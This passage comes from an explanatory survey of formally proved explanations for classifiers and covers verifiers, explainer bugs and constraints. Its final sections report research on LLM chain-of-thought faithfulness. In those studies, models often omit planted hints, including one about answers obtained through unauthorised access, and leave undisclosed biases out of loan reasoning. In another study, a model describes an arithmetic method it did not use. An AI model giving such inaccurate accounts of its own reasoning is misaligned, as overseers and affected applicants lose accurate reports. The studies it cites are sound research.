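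Another way to make the proof easier is to rule out only one alternative decision. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) does this for a dangerous alternative. For example, confusing a stop sign with a 60 km/h sign is more dangerous than confusing it with a no-passing sign. The method, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the score for the dangerous class. It then uses a verifier and binary search to find how many of the top-ranked pixels can change by up to ε without that class overtaking the correct one, which takes only about ten queries for 1,024 pixels. However, ViTaX returns pixels that may change rather than pixels that must stay fixed, and the proof does not rule out a switch to some third class.

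### VeriX and a smaller stand-in for the network

VeriX, which Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett published in 2023, combines the deletion algorithm with a neural network verifier and a perturbation radius. It starts with the pixels to which the output is least sensitive. Its successor, VeriX+, saves queries by testing pixels in groups. Both methods still have to run every query on the full network.

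Bassan and colleagues shrank the network instead, using a technique called *abstraction-refinement*. Their program calculates the range of each unit's output over all the inputs the query covers. It then merges units that behave similarly, such as those whose outputs all stay close to 1, and replaces their contribution to the next layer with a range.

Suppose a unit in the next layer receives 3h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃. Over the inputs in question, h₁ lies between 0.97 and 1, h₂ between 0.98 and 1, and h₃ between 0.2 and 0.9. The program can remove h₁ and h₂ and add the range from 3.89 to 4 in their place, so the verifier only has to track h₃. The true sum always lies within the range that the smaller network produces. So if the predicted class's lowest possible score in the smaller network is at least as high as every other class's highest possible score, the proof also holds for the original network.

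A failed proof is less informative. If h₁ could take any value between 0 and 1, the range would run from 0.98 to 4, and the verifier might fail to prove a true claim. The program deals with this by refining the network step by step:

1. It keeps only 10% of the network's units and tests whether a feature can be free. If the proof succeeds, the feature is free in the original network too.
2. If the proof fails, the program looks for a counterexample and runs it through the original network. If the decision really changes, the feature has to stay fixed.
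3. If the decision doesn't change, the counterexample was a product of the merging. The program splits some of the merged units again, which brings the network to 20% of its original size, and repeats the test. If necessary, it continues up to the full network.

Given enough time, and a verifier that can settle the remaining queries on the full network, this method arrives at the same explanation as the deletion algorithm would with the same order of features. Bassan and colleagues compared the two on three image datasets, and also tested whether the explanations from Anchors were sufficient:

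| | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | GTSRB (traffic signs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time on the full network | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Mean time with abstraction | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time limit for comparing sizes | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Mean size on the full network | 409 of 784 pixels | 449 of 1,024 | 502 of 1,024 |
| Mean size with abstraction | 204 pixels | 308 | 231 |
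| Anchors' sets that were sufficient | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| Anchors' mean time | 0.56 s | 1.17 s | 0.14 s |

Abstraction reduced the time by 36% to 56%. It helped most on the traffic signs, where an average query took 1.9 seconds with 10% of the units and 15.7 seconds with 90%. The explanations were also much shorter under the time limit, because the program freed more pixels before it had to stop. Their size still varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 129 pixels around an average of 204 for the digits.

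The program gave the best results when it changed the size of the network as needed instead of keeping it fixed. When it always kept 10% of the units, the average explanation for a digit had 507 pixels within the time limit, because too many proofs failed. With 90% of the units the average was 373 pixels, because the queries were slow, and with half of them it was 286. The order of the pixels also mattered. In a separate test on digits, the average explanation had 153 pixels when the program started with the least sensitive ones, 176 when it ordered them by Shapley values, and 231 when it went through the image in order.

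The results for Anchors are worse than they may look, because the free features could move only within the radius here, whereas the earlier solver checks let them take any value. Even for these tiny changes, the verifier could not confirm in most cases that the decision would stay the same. However, Anchors is designed only for high precision on random samples, and it is hundreds to tens of thousands of times faster. On the digits, another sampling method, SIS (sufficient input subsets), took 323 seconds on average, longer than the proofs, and only 22% of its sets were sufficient.

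Bassan and colleagues report their largest improvement on a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using images from a wing-mounted camera. Their method took 36 seconds on average, compared with the 8,815 seconds (almost two and a half hours) reported in VeriX's own paper. This result is the hardest to interpret, because differences in hardware and verifiers may account for much of the gap. The 36% to 56% savings are better evidence of what abstraction contributes, because both methods used the same verifier.

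### Reusing earlier queries

Consecutive queries in the deletion algorithm often differ in only one feature, so starting each one from scratch repeats a lot of work. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, which avoids some of this repetition. Like VeriX+, FaVeX starts by testing groups of pixels, but it switches to single pixels once a query about one pixel fails, since large groups of unnecessary pixels are then unlikely. It can also reuse the cases into which the verifier split the previous query.

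FaVeX's most effective shortcut on small networks is a faster search for counterexamples. It takes an input that came close to changing the decision, usually available from the previous query, and varies only the newly freed pixel. This is much quicker than searching the whole region again.

On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLU units and a radius of 0.1, an explanation took 688 seconds when the program tested the pixels one by one, 477 seconds with VeriX+'s group tests and 30 seconds with FaVeX. All three used the same verifier and returned explanations of the same average size. Case reuse helped on some of these small networks but not on larger ones, probably because the best way to split one query is less likely to suit the next when the network is larger.

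### The largest networks so far

The largest network that De Palma and colleagues explained has about 230,000 ReLU units and 17.2 million parameters. With the usual definition of an explanation and a limit of 60 seconds per query, explaining one CIFAR-10 image took about seven hours, and the verifier found no counterexamples. The explanations contained 731 of the 1,024 pixels on average, and each of those pixels was kept only because the verifier ran out of time while checking it. The pixels in each explanation were sufficient together, but the method could not determine whether any particular one was necessary.

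De Palma and colleagues therefore changed the definition. Their *verifier-optimal* explanation divides the pixels into three groups: those that the verifier has proved can vary together, those for which it has found a counterexample, and those that it could not decide. The last two groups together form the explanation. Unlike the usual method, theirs also lets the undecided pixels vary in later queries. This makes the remaining claims easier to refute, so the verifier wastes less time on failed proofs. The results for CIFAR-10 show how the cost rises with the size of the network:

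| ReLU units | Radius, in brightness steps | Images tested | Mean time | Pixels in the explanation | Of which undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 100 | 14 s | 204 | not counted separately |
| 24,600 | 8 | 10 | 1,151 s | 462 | 252 |
| 230,000 | 16 | 3 | 6,533 s | 733 | 266 |

The first row uses the usual definition, and the radius grows with the network, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of network size. The figures for the largest network come from only three images.

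Under the new definition, a counterexample for one pixel may depend on changes to the undecided pixels, so it doesn't prove that the pixel is necessary. In a nine-feature example from the same paper, the usual method proves that feature 8 can vary as long as features 6, 7 and 9 stay fixed. The new method leaves feature 7 undecided and lets it vary, then finds a counterexample for feature 8 and so ranks it among the most important features. The new method's larger explanation is still sufficient, but it includes feature 8, which the usual method had shown to be unnecessary.

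According to De Palma and colleagues, explanations in which every feature is known to be necessary had previously been possible only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU units. This seems to conflict with the abstraction-refinement study, whose CIFAR-10 network has about four million weights. The radius may explain much of the difference, because a quarter of a brightness step leaves far fewer units able to switch than 16 steps do. It therefore means little to say how large a network these methods can handle without giving the radius.

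Even the network with 230,000 units was a favourable case, because its developers had trained it to resist small perturbations in a way that a verifier can prove. De Palma and colleagues describe such networks as small compared with those in many real applications.

### Designing a network that is easier to explain

Instead of waiting for faster verifiers, a bank could choose a model with a structure that makes proofs easier. In a *neural additive model*, each feature passes through its own small network, and the model adds up the results:

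f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant, and a yes/no classifier outputs yes if the total is at least zero. The small networks can represent complicated curves, so the model is more flexible than a linear one. But it can still be explained in much the same way as the single neuron, by working out how much each feature could lower the total and freeing features in order, starting with those that could lower it least.

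Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) developed this idea in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*. A verifier cannot easily calculate exactly how far each small network's output could fall, so their program narrows the range only until it can sort the features by this possible fall. These calculations can run in parallel. The program then uses binary search to find how many features it can free, starting with those that could lower the output least, which takes about five queries to the whole model for 30 features. The result is a smallest sufficient reason for the chosen radius. Sorting takes longer if the possible falls for two features are almost equal, but for networks with ReLU units it still finishes after a number of steps proportional to the model's size.

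On a breast-cancer dataset, the new method's explanations had an average of 4.0 features and took an average of 36 seconds. The deletion algorithm took about 635 seconds and returned more than 16 features with either of the two orders it used. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, the new method was slower, taking 318 seconds compared with 146 or 250 for the deletion algorithm, depending on the order. Its explanations were still shorter, with 5.6 features instead of 15.6 or 9.5.

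People usually interpret additive models by plotting each feature's curve, since the curves together make up the whole model. Bassan and colleagues tested whether this is reliable by replacing each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This produced explanations in five to seven seconds, but only 31% of those for one credit dataset and 25% of those for HELOC were sufficient. Sampling can miss a narrow dip between two points, and such a dip can be enough to reverse a decision. Guaranteeing an explanation may therefore require a verifier, even for a model that people can read one curve at a time.

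The main drawback of additive models is that they exclude *interactions*, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, no additive model can represent a rule that outputs yes when exactly one of two answers is yes. One solution is to add small networks that each take two or more features. But Refaeli and colleagues proved that finding a smallest sufficient reason can then be as hard as it is for general networks, even if the number of features in each small network is capped.

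The analysis is harder here because the small networks share features. Suppose the first network takes features 1 and 2, the second takes features 2 and 3, and only feature 2 is free. If feature 2 is 0, the first network contributes −2 and the second contributes 3. If it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 in both cases, so the decision does not change. But adding the worst result from each network separately gives −4, a total that cannot occur because the two worst results need different values of feature 2.

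Refaeli and colleagues propose two ways around this. The first is to accept the overestimate and call a set *strongly sufficient* only if it passes this stricter test. Every strongly sufficient set is also sufficient in the ordinary sense. The program can find a smallest strongly sufficient set with a manageable number of queries, though it may contain more features than an ordinary sufficient reason. The second is to design the model so that only certain features can interact. If the features form small, separate groups, the program can treat each group as a unit and find a smallest reason in the ordinary sense.

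Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on nine tabular datasets, with small networks of at most two features and a radius of 0.1. The strict test was faster than the deletion algorithm on eight datasets but gave the shortest explanations on only four. Using separate groups gave the shortest explanations on all nine and was the fastest method on seven. On HELOC, explanations from separate groups contained 21% of the features on average and took about 12 minutes, while those from the deletion algorithm contained at least 55% and took about 50 minutes.

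Restricting the models to separate groups hardly affected accuracy, which ranged from 1.1 percentage points lower to 1.6 points higher than in models that allowed every pair of features to interact. More complex interactions can improve a model but make it harder to explain. On a bike-rental dataset, allowing small networks to use up to four features instead of two raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%. The method explained every test case with up to three features per network, but had much more difficulty finishing with four.

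## What a proved explanation can still get wrong

A proof establishes a claim about the constraints that the solver received. The program that wrote those constraints may contain a bug, or the constraints may describe a slightly different model from the one the bank uses or allow for applicants who could not exist. Even without these problems, a proof can be useless to the applicant who reads it.

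### Bugs in the explainer

PyXAI is a Python library that computes sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues say their library's explanations are faithful because it works from the model itself. In *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025), Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva checked the library's output against the formal definitions. Some of the "sufficient reasons" it returned were not sufficient, and many more were sufficient but not minimal.

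In their reply, *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, PyXAI's developers confirmed that the library had mishandled ties in random forests with two classes, which made some explanations incorrect. Suppose a bank uses a forest of two trees. One votes to approve anyone with an income, the other votes to approve anyone with a guarantor and no debt, and a tie means refusal. Applicant A has an income, a guarantor and no debt, and she needs all three to be approved. An explainer that counted ties as approvals would give her income as a sufficient reason. The bank would refuse B, who also has an income but gets only the first tree's vote, so submitting B's application would expose the mistake.

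PyXAI's developers fixed the bug and said that such cases did not look frequent in the paper's results. They would probably be rarer in forests with more trees, and a forest with an odd number of trees can't tie.

The developers blamed most of the other discrepancies on a difference in definitions. In their example, a model approves a drug for anyone over 5 who is either no older than 30 or has not had a certain vaccine. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, the only sufficient reason for approval under the usual definition is that she is 25, since the vaccine makes no difference at that age. PyXAI builds reasons from the conditions in the trees and finds two: "over 5 and no older than 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". The second counts as an error under the usual definition because it includes her vaccination status, which is unnecessary. But that reason also applies to unvaccinated people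 of 50, and the words "over 5" could alert a doctor that the model would approve the drug for a six-year-old.

This is a reasonable defence of the longer reasons. It also means that vaccination is irrelevant under one definition but part of a reason under the other, so anyone who publishes a proved explanation should state which definition it meets.

According to PyXAI, another reason some contrastive explanations in the paper were wrong is that they ignored connections between conditions in different trees. Such connections are common. PyXAI's *Coverage Reasons* gives the example that a value above 30 must also be above 20. The library keeps these connections in a separate "domain theory". If the user leaves it out, the solver can change one condition without the others and return an explanation that corresponds to no real input. With the theory included, PyXAI gave a correct explanation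 based on a different feature.

Both sides have a stake in this dispute, because the critics develop rival explainers and the developers were defending their own. But neither side disputes the tie bug, which was in a library promoted as faithful. Marques-Silva sensibly concludes that formal guarantees only matter if someone can check the programs that are supposed to provide them.

### Certified explainers and checkable proofs

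Proving the explainer itself correct can rule out such bugs. Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023) did this in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* using Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and then extracted code from the proofs. Their explainer handles *monotonic* classifiers, in which raising an input never lowers the class.

The loan rule is monotonic if we count "no debt" as 1 and "debt" as 0. To test whether A's income is sufficient, an explainer gives her the worst possible answers to the other questions, no guarantor and a debt, and runs the model once. The rule still approves her, and better answers can't change that, so everyone with an income gets the loan. An algorithm this simple is a good candidate for a first certified explainer. Extending the work has been slow. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) still deals with monotonic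 classifiers, and a certified explainer for random forests, rozlynd's *Formally Certified Random Forest Explainer*, is unfinished.

Neural network verifiers are so large that proving one correct would be close to infeasible. Instead, a verifier can output a certificate with each proof, and a much smaller program can check it. Take the single neuron that can replace the loan rule, and suppose a verifier claims that it never refuses anyone with an income. For a refusal, all of these would have to hold:

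- 2 × income + guarantor − debt ≤ 0.5
- −income ≤ −1
- −guarantor ≤ 0
- debt ≤ 1

The certificate is a list of multipliers, here 1, 2, 1 and 1. The checker multiplies each line by its multiplier and adds the results. The variables cancel, leaving 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so no such applicant exists. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a list of linear constraints is contradictory. Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, can produce proofs that a checker confirms this way.

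A certificate catches mistakes in the verifier's reasoning. It can't show that the four lines describe the model the bank is running.

### When the encoding and the deployed model differ

XGBoost, a popular program for training boosted trees, starts each prediction from a number called the base score and then adds the outputs of the trees. PyXAI's *Release Notes* report that versions of XGBoost after 1.7.3 stored this number differently, and that PyXAI produced incorrect predictions and explanations with those versions until its own version 2.0.0 fixed this. That release also corrected how PyXAI handled some feature values in models from LightGBM, a similar program.

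For a yes/no decision, XGBoost converts a base score p to ln(p / (1 − p)) before adding it to the trees' outputs. Suppose one tree adds 1 for an income, another adds 1 for a guarantor with no debt, and the bank approves totals above zero. With a base score of 0.2, the total starts at about −1.39, so an applicant needs both points. Without the base score, either point would be enough, so an explainer that ignored it would again produce the explanation that A's income guarantees approval.

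Comparing the explainer's scores with the deployed model's on past applications is a better test than comparing their decisions. Both would approve A, so the decision on her application alone would not reveal the fault, but her scores of 2 and 0.61 would. It is also better to repeat the comparison after every software update.

Rounding can cause a smaller mismatch. Logical encodings of boosted trees, such as the one in *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026), use exact arithmetic on real numbers, while a deployed model rounds. In the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 plus 0.2 comes to slightly more than 0.3. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose total exceeds 0.3, and an applicant's scores are 0.1 and 0.2. She would be approved under exact arithmetic but refused by the bank's computer. An analyst can protect a proof by requiring the total to clear the threshold by more than any possible rounding error.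 For example, the neuron's total for someone with an income is at least 1, well above its threshold of 0.5.

The code around the model can also affect decisions. A fraud filter might refuse some applicants before their applications reach the model, and then no proof about the model would explain those refusals. The best remedy is to include the surrounding code in the formal representation. If that code is too complicated to include, the analyst can submit test applications through the bank's real form, which may expose a mismatch but can't prove there is none.

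### Impossible inputs

A proof can also cover the right model but the wrong set of inputs. Suppose a clinic's model postpones an X-ray if the patient is female and pregnant. For a pregnant woman, the sufficient reason contains both facts, because the solver's inputs include a pregnant man, whose X-ray the model would not postpone. If the analyst adds the constraint that men can't be pregnant, pregnancy alone is sufficient.

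Yu and colleagues describe a more realistic example, in which a model predicts a man's income from six features. The only sufficient reason for the prediction consists of his education, marital status, occupation and relationship. Adding the rule that every husband is married makes marital status redundant, which leaves three features. The rule also affects the contrastive explanations. Without it, changing only his marital status can change the prediction, but he would then be an unmarried husband. A realistic alternative has to change his relationship as well.

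An explanation that takes constraints into account can cite a feature the model never uses. Suppose a bank looks only at income, and everyone with a stable income also has a bank account. The bank refuses a woman with neither. "No income" is a sufficient reason for the refusal. Given the constraint, so is "no bank account", since nobody without an account has a stable income. The second reason is logically correct, but the bank never looks at accounts, and opening one would not help her.

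Suppose a model approves an applicant exactly when one field, "passes the affordability check", is "yes", and that field is "yes" exactly when at least ten of 20 other answers are "yes". If an applicant answers yes to all 20, any ten of those answers guarantee approval. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten, so the approval has 184,756 sufficient reasons besides the one that names the field the model uses. Cooper and Amgoud call such extra reasons superfluous and show that their number can grow exponentially.

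Their remedy is to compare *coverage*, the set of possible inputs to which a reason applies. They discard a reason if another applies to all the same inputs and more. For example, they discard "no bank account" because "no income" covers everyone without an account, as well as people who have an account but no income. Likewise, the affordability check covers everyone with any particular ten yes answers, and other people too. PyXAI offers this kind of explanation for random forests. Comparing coverage takes more computation, because the program has to compare a reason with other reasons as well as look for exceptions to it. Cooper and Amgoud can reduce the computation by using a sample of inputs, but the reasons can then contradict each other.

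Choosing an explanation by coverage doesn't always identify the feature the model uses. If every applicant with an income also had a guarantor, and vice versa, "has an income" and "has a guarantor" would cover the same people. Under Cooper and Amgoud's strictest definition, only one of them would remain, and that could be the guarantor even if the bank's model used only income. A proof with constraints therefore depends on the applicants as well as the model, unlike a proof over the whole input space.

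Constraints can also be false, including a few of the rules that Yu and colleagues learn from data. Their program therefore lists the rules each explanation relied on, so that a reader who doubts a rule can reject the explanation.

A proof restricted to nearby inputs can also mislead. Suppose a bank approves anyone who earns at least €2,000 a month, and an applicant earns €2,300. Within a perturbation radius of €100, his sufficient reason is empty, and he might think his income didn't matter. The analyst should at least give the radius in units he understands. She could also tell him that the decision can't change until his income falls by more than €300.

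### Allowing a few exceptions

Another way to shorten an explanation is to tolerate exceptions. A *probabilistic sufficient reason* is a set S of features for which

P(κ(x) = κ(v) | x agrees with v on S) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold such as 0.95. This is the same quantity as an anchor's precision, but with a formal representation a program can in principle calculate it by counting inputs. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, present such reasons as a remedy for explanations that are too long for people to take in.

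These reasons are harder to compute because fixing another feature can make the decision less certain. Among all eight loan applicants, 62.5% get the loan, but among those with debt only half do. The deletion algorithm relies on this never happening. Here it explains the approval of an applicant with a guarantor, no debt and no income, with a threshold of 70% and all eight combinations equally likely:

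| Pass | Feature freed | Answers still fixed | Share approved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | guarantor | no income, no debt | 50% | fix again |
| 1 | debt | no income, guarantor | 50% | fix again |
| 1 | income | guarantor, no debt | 100% | leave free |
| 2 | guarantor | no debt | 75% | leave free |
| 2 | debt | none | 62.5% | fix again |

The first pass keeps the guarantor, but it is no longer necessary once income is free, so the second pass leaves only "no debt". This result is still only *locally minimal*. The algorithm can't free any single remaining feature, though in a larger example it might be able to free several together. Izza and colleagues accept this because computing fully minimal probabilistic reasons is usually unrealistic.

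The applicant also loses the guarantee. "No debt" is a reason for approval at the 70% threshold, and "no income" is a reason for refusal, since three of the four applicants without an income are refused. These reasons conflict for someone with no debt and no income, as Clive and Bessie discovered at the pub. A higher threshold makes such conflicts rarer, but any threshold below 100% leaves some people with a reason that may not hold for them. The probability also depends on which applicants the analyst considers likely, so she has to defend that choice as well as the threshold.

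### Too many reasons, or too long a reason

If the model in the affordability example counted the 20 answers itself, all 184,756 reasons would be genuine. No reason would cover everyone that another covers, so comparing coverage would not remove any of them. Yet the whole list could be replaced by one sentence, "at least ten yes answers guarantee approval". The difficulty would come from explaining decisions with sets of individual answers, not from the model.

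When no such summary exists, the analyst has to choose which explanation to give. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving people the one that applies most broadly, because it is the most likely to seem sensible. For A, that would be her income, which Anchors also picks for its greater coverage. But if A is about to leave her job, she needs to know that her guarantor and lack of debt are also enough. The analyst could instead ask her which of her circumstances may change, hold the others fixed and check whether they still guarantee the decision.

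Proved explanations of images often contain hundreds of pixels. De Palma and colleagues show one, for a handwritten digit, that they consider "too large to be meaningful". They make the picture more readable by using one colour for the pixels where the verifier found a change of decision and another for those it could not decide. The pixels in the first colour suggest how the digit could turn into another, but not which pixels are enough to guarantee the decision. Sufficiency is proved only for the two groups together.

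Even a short explanation can be unhelpful if it fixes a numerical feature at one exact value. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) therefore proposes using sets or ranges of values instead, like those described earlier for income.

A sufficient reason guarantees the predicted class but not the model's confidence, which the reader may also care about. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* sets out to solve this problem. Suppose the neuron's total, minus its threshold of 0.5, passes through a logistic function to give a probability. A's probability of approval is 92%. Her income is enough to keep her approved, but if she lost her guarantor and took on debt, the probability would fall to 62%. That difference could matter to her if the bank sends uncertain cases to a loan officer.

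### Whether people understand proved explanations

There appears to be no well-known user study comparing proved explanations with feature attributions or examples, although a smaller one may exist. Such a gap would not be unusual in explainable AI. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gives its main finding in its title and cites an earlier review of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop, none of which included empirical testing.

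The closest evidence comes from *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which participants saw explanations that resembled feature attributions and tried to predict a simulated AI's decisions. The researchers had defined how the AI worked, so they knew exactly how correct each explanation was. Making the explanations less correct reduced the number of participants who predicted well. But even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used.

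A sufficient reason is a simpler claim than a list of scores, so people might find it easier to use, but they might also misread it. B could take "your income was enough" to mean that he would have been refused without it, which is true for him but would be false for A. A useful study would ask participants about such cases, not just whether they liked the explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that almost any explanation makes users more satisfied than none, whether or not it is correct. In Baer and colleagues' study, participants' own ratings tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

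### A proof about the model, not the world

A proved explanation can accurately describe a bad decision. If a classifier labels a husky a wolf because of the snow behind it, a verifier may correctly prove that the snowy pixels are sufficient for that wrong label. Similarly, proving that A's income guarantees her approval doesn't make her more likely to repay the loan.

A proved explanation of one decision can also miss unfairness in the model. Suppose a bank approves anyone with an income, and also men with a guarantor. For a man with both, the most general reason is his income, so the explanation doesn't mention sex, and changing his sex alone would not change the decision. But the bank refuses a woman who has a guarantor and no income, and approves a man with the same answers. To find this, the analyst has to query the whole model, using the solver to look for two applicants who differ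 only in sex and get different decisions. Even if no such pair exists, the model may use a feature closely linked to sex, such as part-time work, and a proof that names part-time work won't reveal the link.

An explanation also does not necessarily identify a cause. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, criticise popular methods for giving importance to features that are statistically independent of what the model predicts. They want researchers to define the problem formally first. Formal explanations have an exact definition, but it doesn't remove this difficulty because it concerns the model's output.

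Suppose a clinic weighs patients in their clothes and also records the weight of the clothes. Its model subtracts the clothes' weight and flags anyone over 80 kg. A patient weighs 83 kg dressed and her clothes weigh 5 kg, so the model doesn't flag her. The weight of the clothes belongs in her sufficient reason, because with lighter clothes and the same reading she could be over the limit. The model is right to use it. But clothes don't affect body weight, and a reader who took the proof as medical evidence might conclude that wearing heavier clothes makes people lose weight.

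Applicant C could make a similar mistake about her loan. The solver can prove that the bank's model would approve her if she had no existing debt. If the form asked only about bank loans, she could be approved by paying off that debt with money borrowed from her brother, but she would be no better able to repay the new loan.

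## Explaining large language models

Every model so far has had a fixed list of features and a clearly defined output. Suppose the bank instead pastes each application, in the applicant's own words, into a *large language model* (LLM), a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word). The LLM writes its answer one token at a time. Many developers publish their LLMs' weights, so an analyst may have the same access to the LLM as to a small loan network, but she still can't prove why it approved A.

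### Why the weights are not enough

One obstacle is size. The largest network in the proofs described earlier has 17.2 million parameters. DeepSeek-R1, an LLM with public weights, has 671 billion, about 39,000 times as many. It also has to run again for every token it writes, and many LLMs now write out long reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 such models and found that their median reasoning length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the analyst would need a copy of the network's constraints for every token to encode the whole path from application to decision.

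Text also makes it hard to say which inputs a proof should cover. If the rest of the application can contain any text, almost no short reason is sufficient. "I have a stable income" can't guarantee approval if the next words may be "until Friday", or an instruction to refuse everyone. A perturbation radius doesn't help much, because an LLM turns each token into a list of numbers, and a small region around one token's numbers usually contains no other token. The proof would then cover only one real text, along with infinitely many inputs that don't correspond to any text. The analyst could list allowed replacements, such as synonyms, but she would have to decide which words mean the same thing.

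She also needs an exact statement of what to prove. The loan rule outputs "approve" or "reject", but an LLM might write "We would be glad to help once you have cleared your debt". She can avoid this by asking for a one-word answer and comparing the scores of the two possible words. This gives her a precise property of that one word, but nobody has a comparable formula for "does not mislead applicants".

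### Asking the model for its reasons

Unlike the other models in these examples, an LLM can write its own explanation. Its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before the answer, resembles the list MYCIN could print of the rules that had produced its diagnosis. Unlike that list, the chain of thought may leave out something that changed the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a known influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

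Young repeated the experiment with 12 models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer chosen at random. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint. Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the one hinted at. This happened in 10,276 cases, excluding those with a hint that only reordered the options.

Two automatic methods then judged the reasoning. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords, such as "professor", and sent the rest to a panel of three LLMs.

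| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | According to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this" | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The grading system expects this" | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
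| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap for the professor hint probably arises because a model can mention an influence without admitting that it mattered. For example, it might write that a professor favours B, then present an unrelated argument for B. The keyword search would accept this, but Sonnet might not. Nobody checked a sample of these judgements by hand, so it is hard to say which column is more accurate.

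The rates varied just as much between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, as judged by Sonnet. Larger models did not do consistently better. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. These percentages therefore describe a model in a particular test and don't measure its honesty in general.

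Some answers may also have changed by chance, since Young compared single runs. In those cases, the hint would have had no influence to acknowledge. This would matter most for the "you chose this before" hint, which changed only about 11% of answers, so chance may partly explain its low acknowledgement rate.

A reader who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a rougher test based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so Young's suggestion that models "systematically suppress" the information is too strong. Even so, a bank that sends applicants only the final answer would leave out most of these influences.

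### Loan decisions with an unmentioned influence

Planted hints are artificial, and a bank would care more about influences that occur in real applications. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a program that looks for them using only queries. One of their three tasks was approving loans, with 2,500 invented applications. The program works in four steps:

1. An LLM reads 30 applications and suggests details that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's religion.
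2. For each detail, the program writes two versions of an application that differ only in that detail, and has the tested model decide on both.
3. It counts the pairs with different decisions. If the detail doesn't matter, about as many pairs should favour one version as the other, so a clear imbalance is evidence of an influence.
4. It checks whether the model's reasoning cites the detail as a reason in those pairs. If this happens in at most 30% of them, the program reports an unmentioned influence.

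A sentence about religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than the same applicants without that affiliation, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair with identical debts, the model's reasoning treated the debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

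A person reading either text alone would probably find it convincing, which makes the result more worrying than its size suggests. European law requires a bank to describe the procedure it actually applied, and a bank that passes such reasons on to applicants may not be doing so.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models and also looked at hiring and university admissions. The effects they found in hiring were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points, and those involving gender or race favoured women and applicants with names associated with Black people. About a third of the detected effects are uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals included zero. The program corrects for testing many details at once, but it can only find influences that an LLM has suggested. It can therefore show that a stated explanation is incomplete, but it cannot show that one is complete.

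### Replacing parts of the model with something readable

The analyst can also look inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model gave the method taught in schools, which is to add the last digits and carry the 1.

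Lindsey and colleagues found these paths with an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how parts of a network contribute to one output. Ameisen and colleagues had described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). LLMs are *transformers*, a type of network with two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately. Neurons in the MLP layers often respond to things that seem unrelated, so the method substitutes something easier to read:

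1. Train a replacement for the MLP layers. It has many more units than they do, but its training discourages it from using many at once, so each unit is more likely to match one concept. These units are called *internal features*, and unlike the features of a loan application, they are not inputs.
2. Run the original model on one prompt and record how far the replacement's output is from that of the original layers. Add the differences back as *error terms*.
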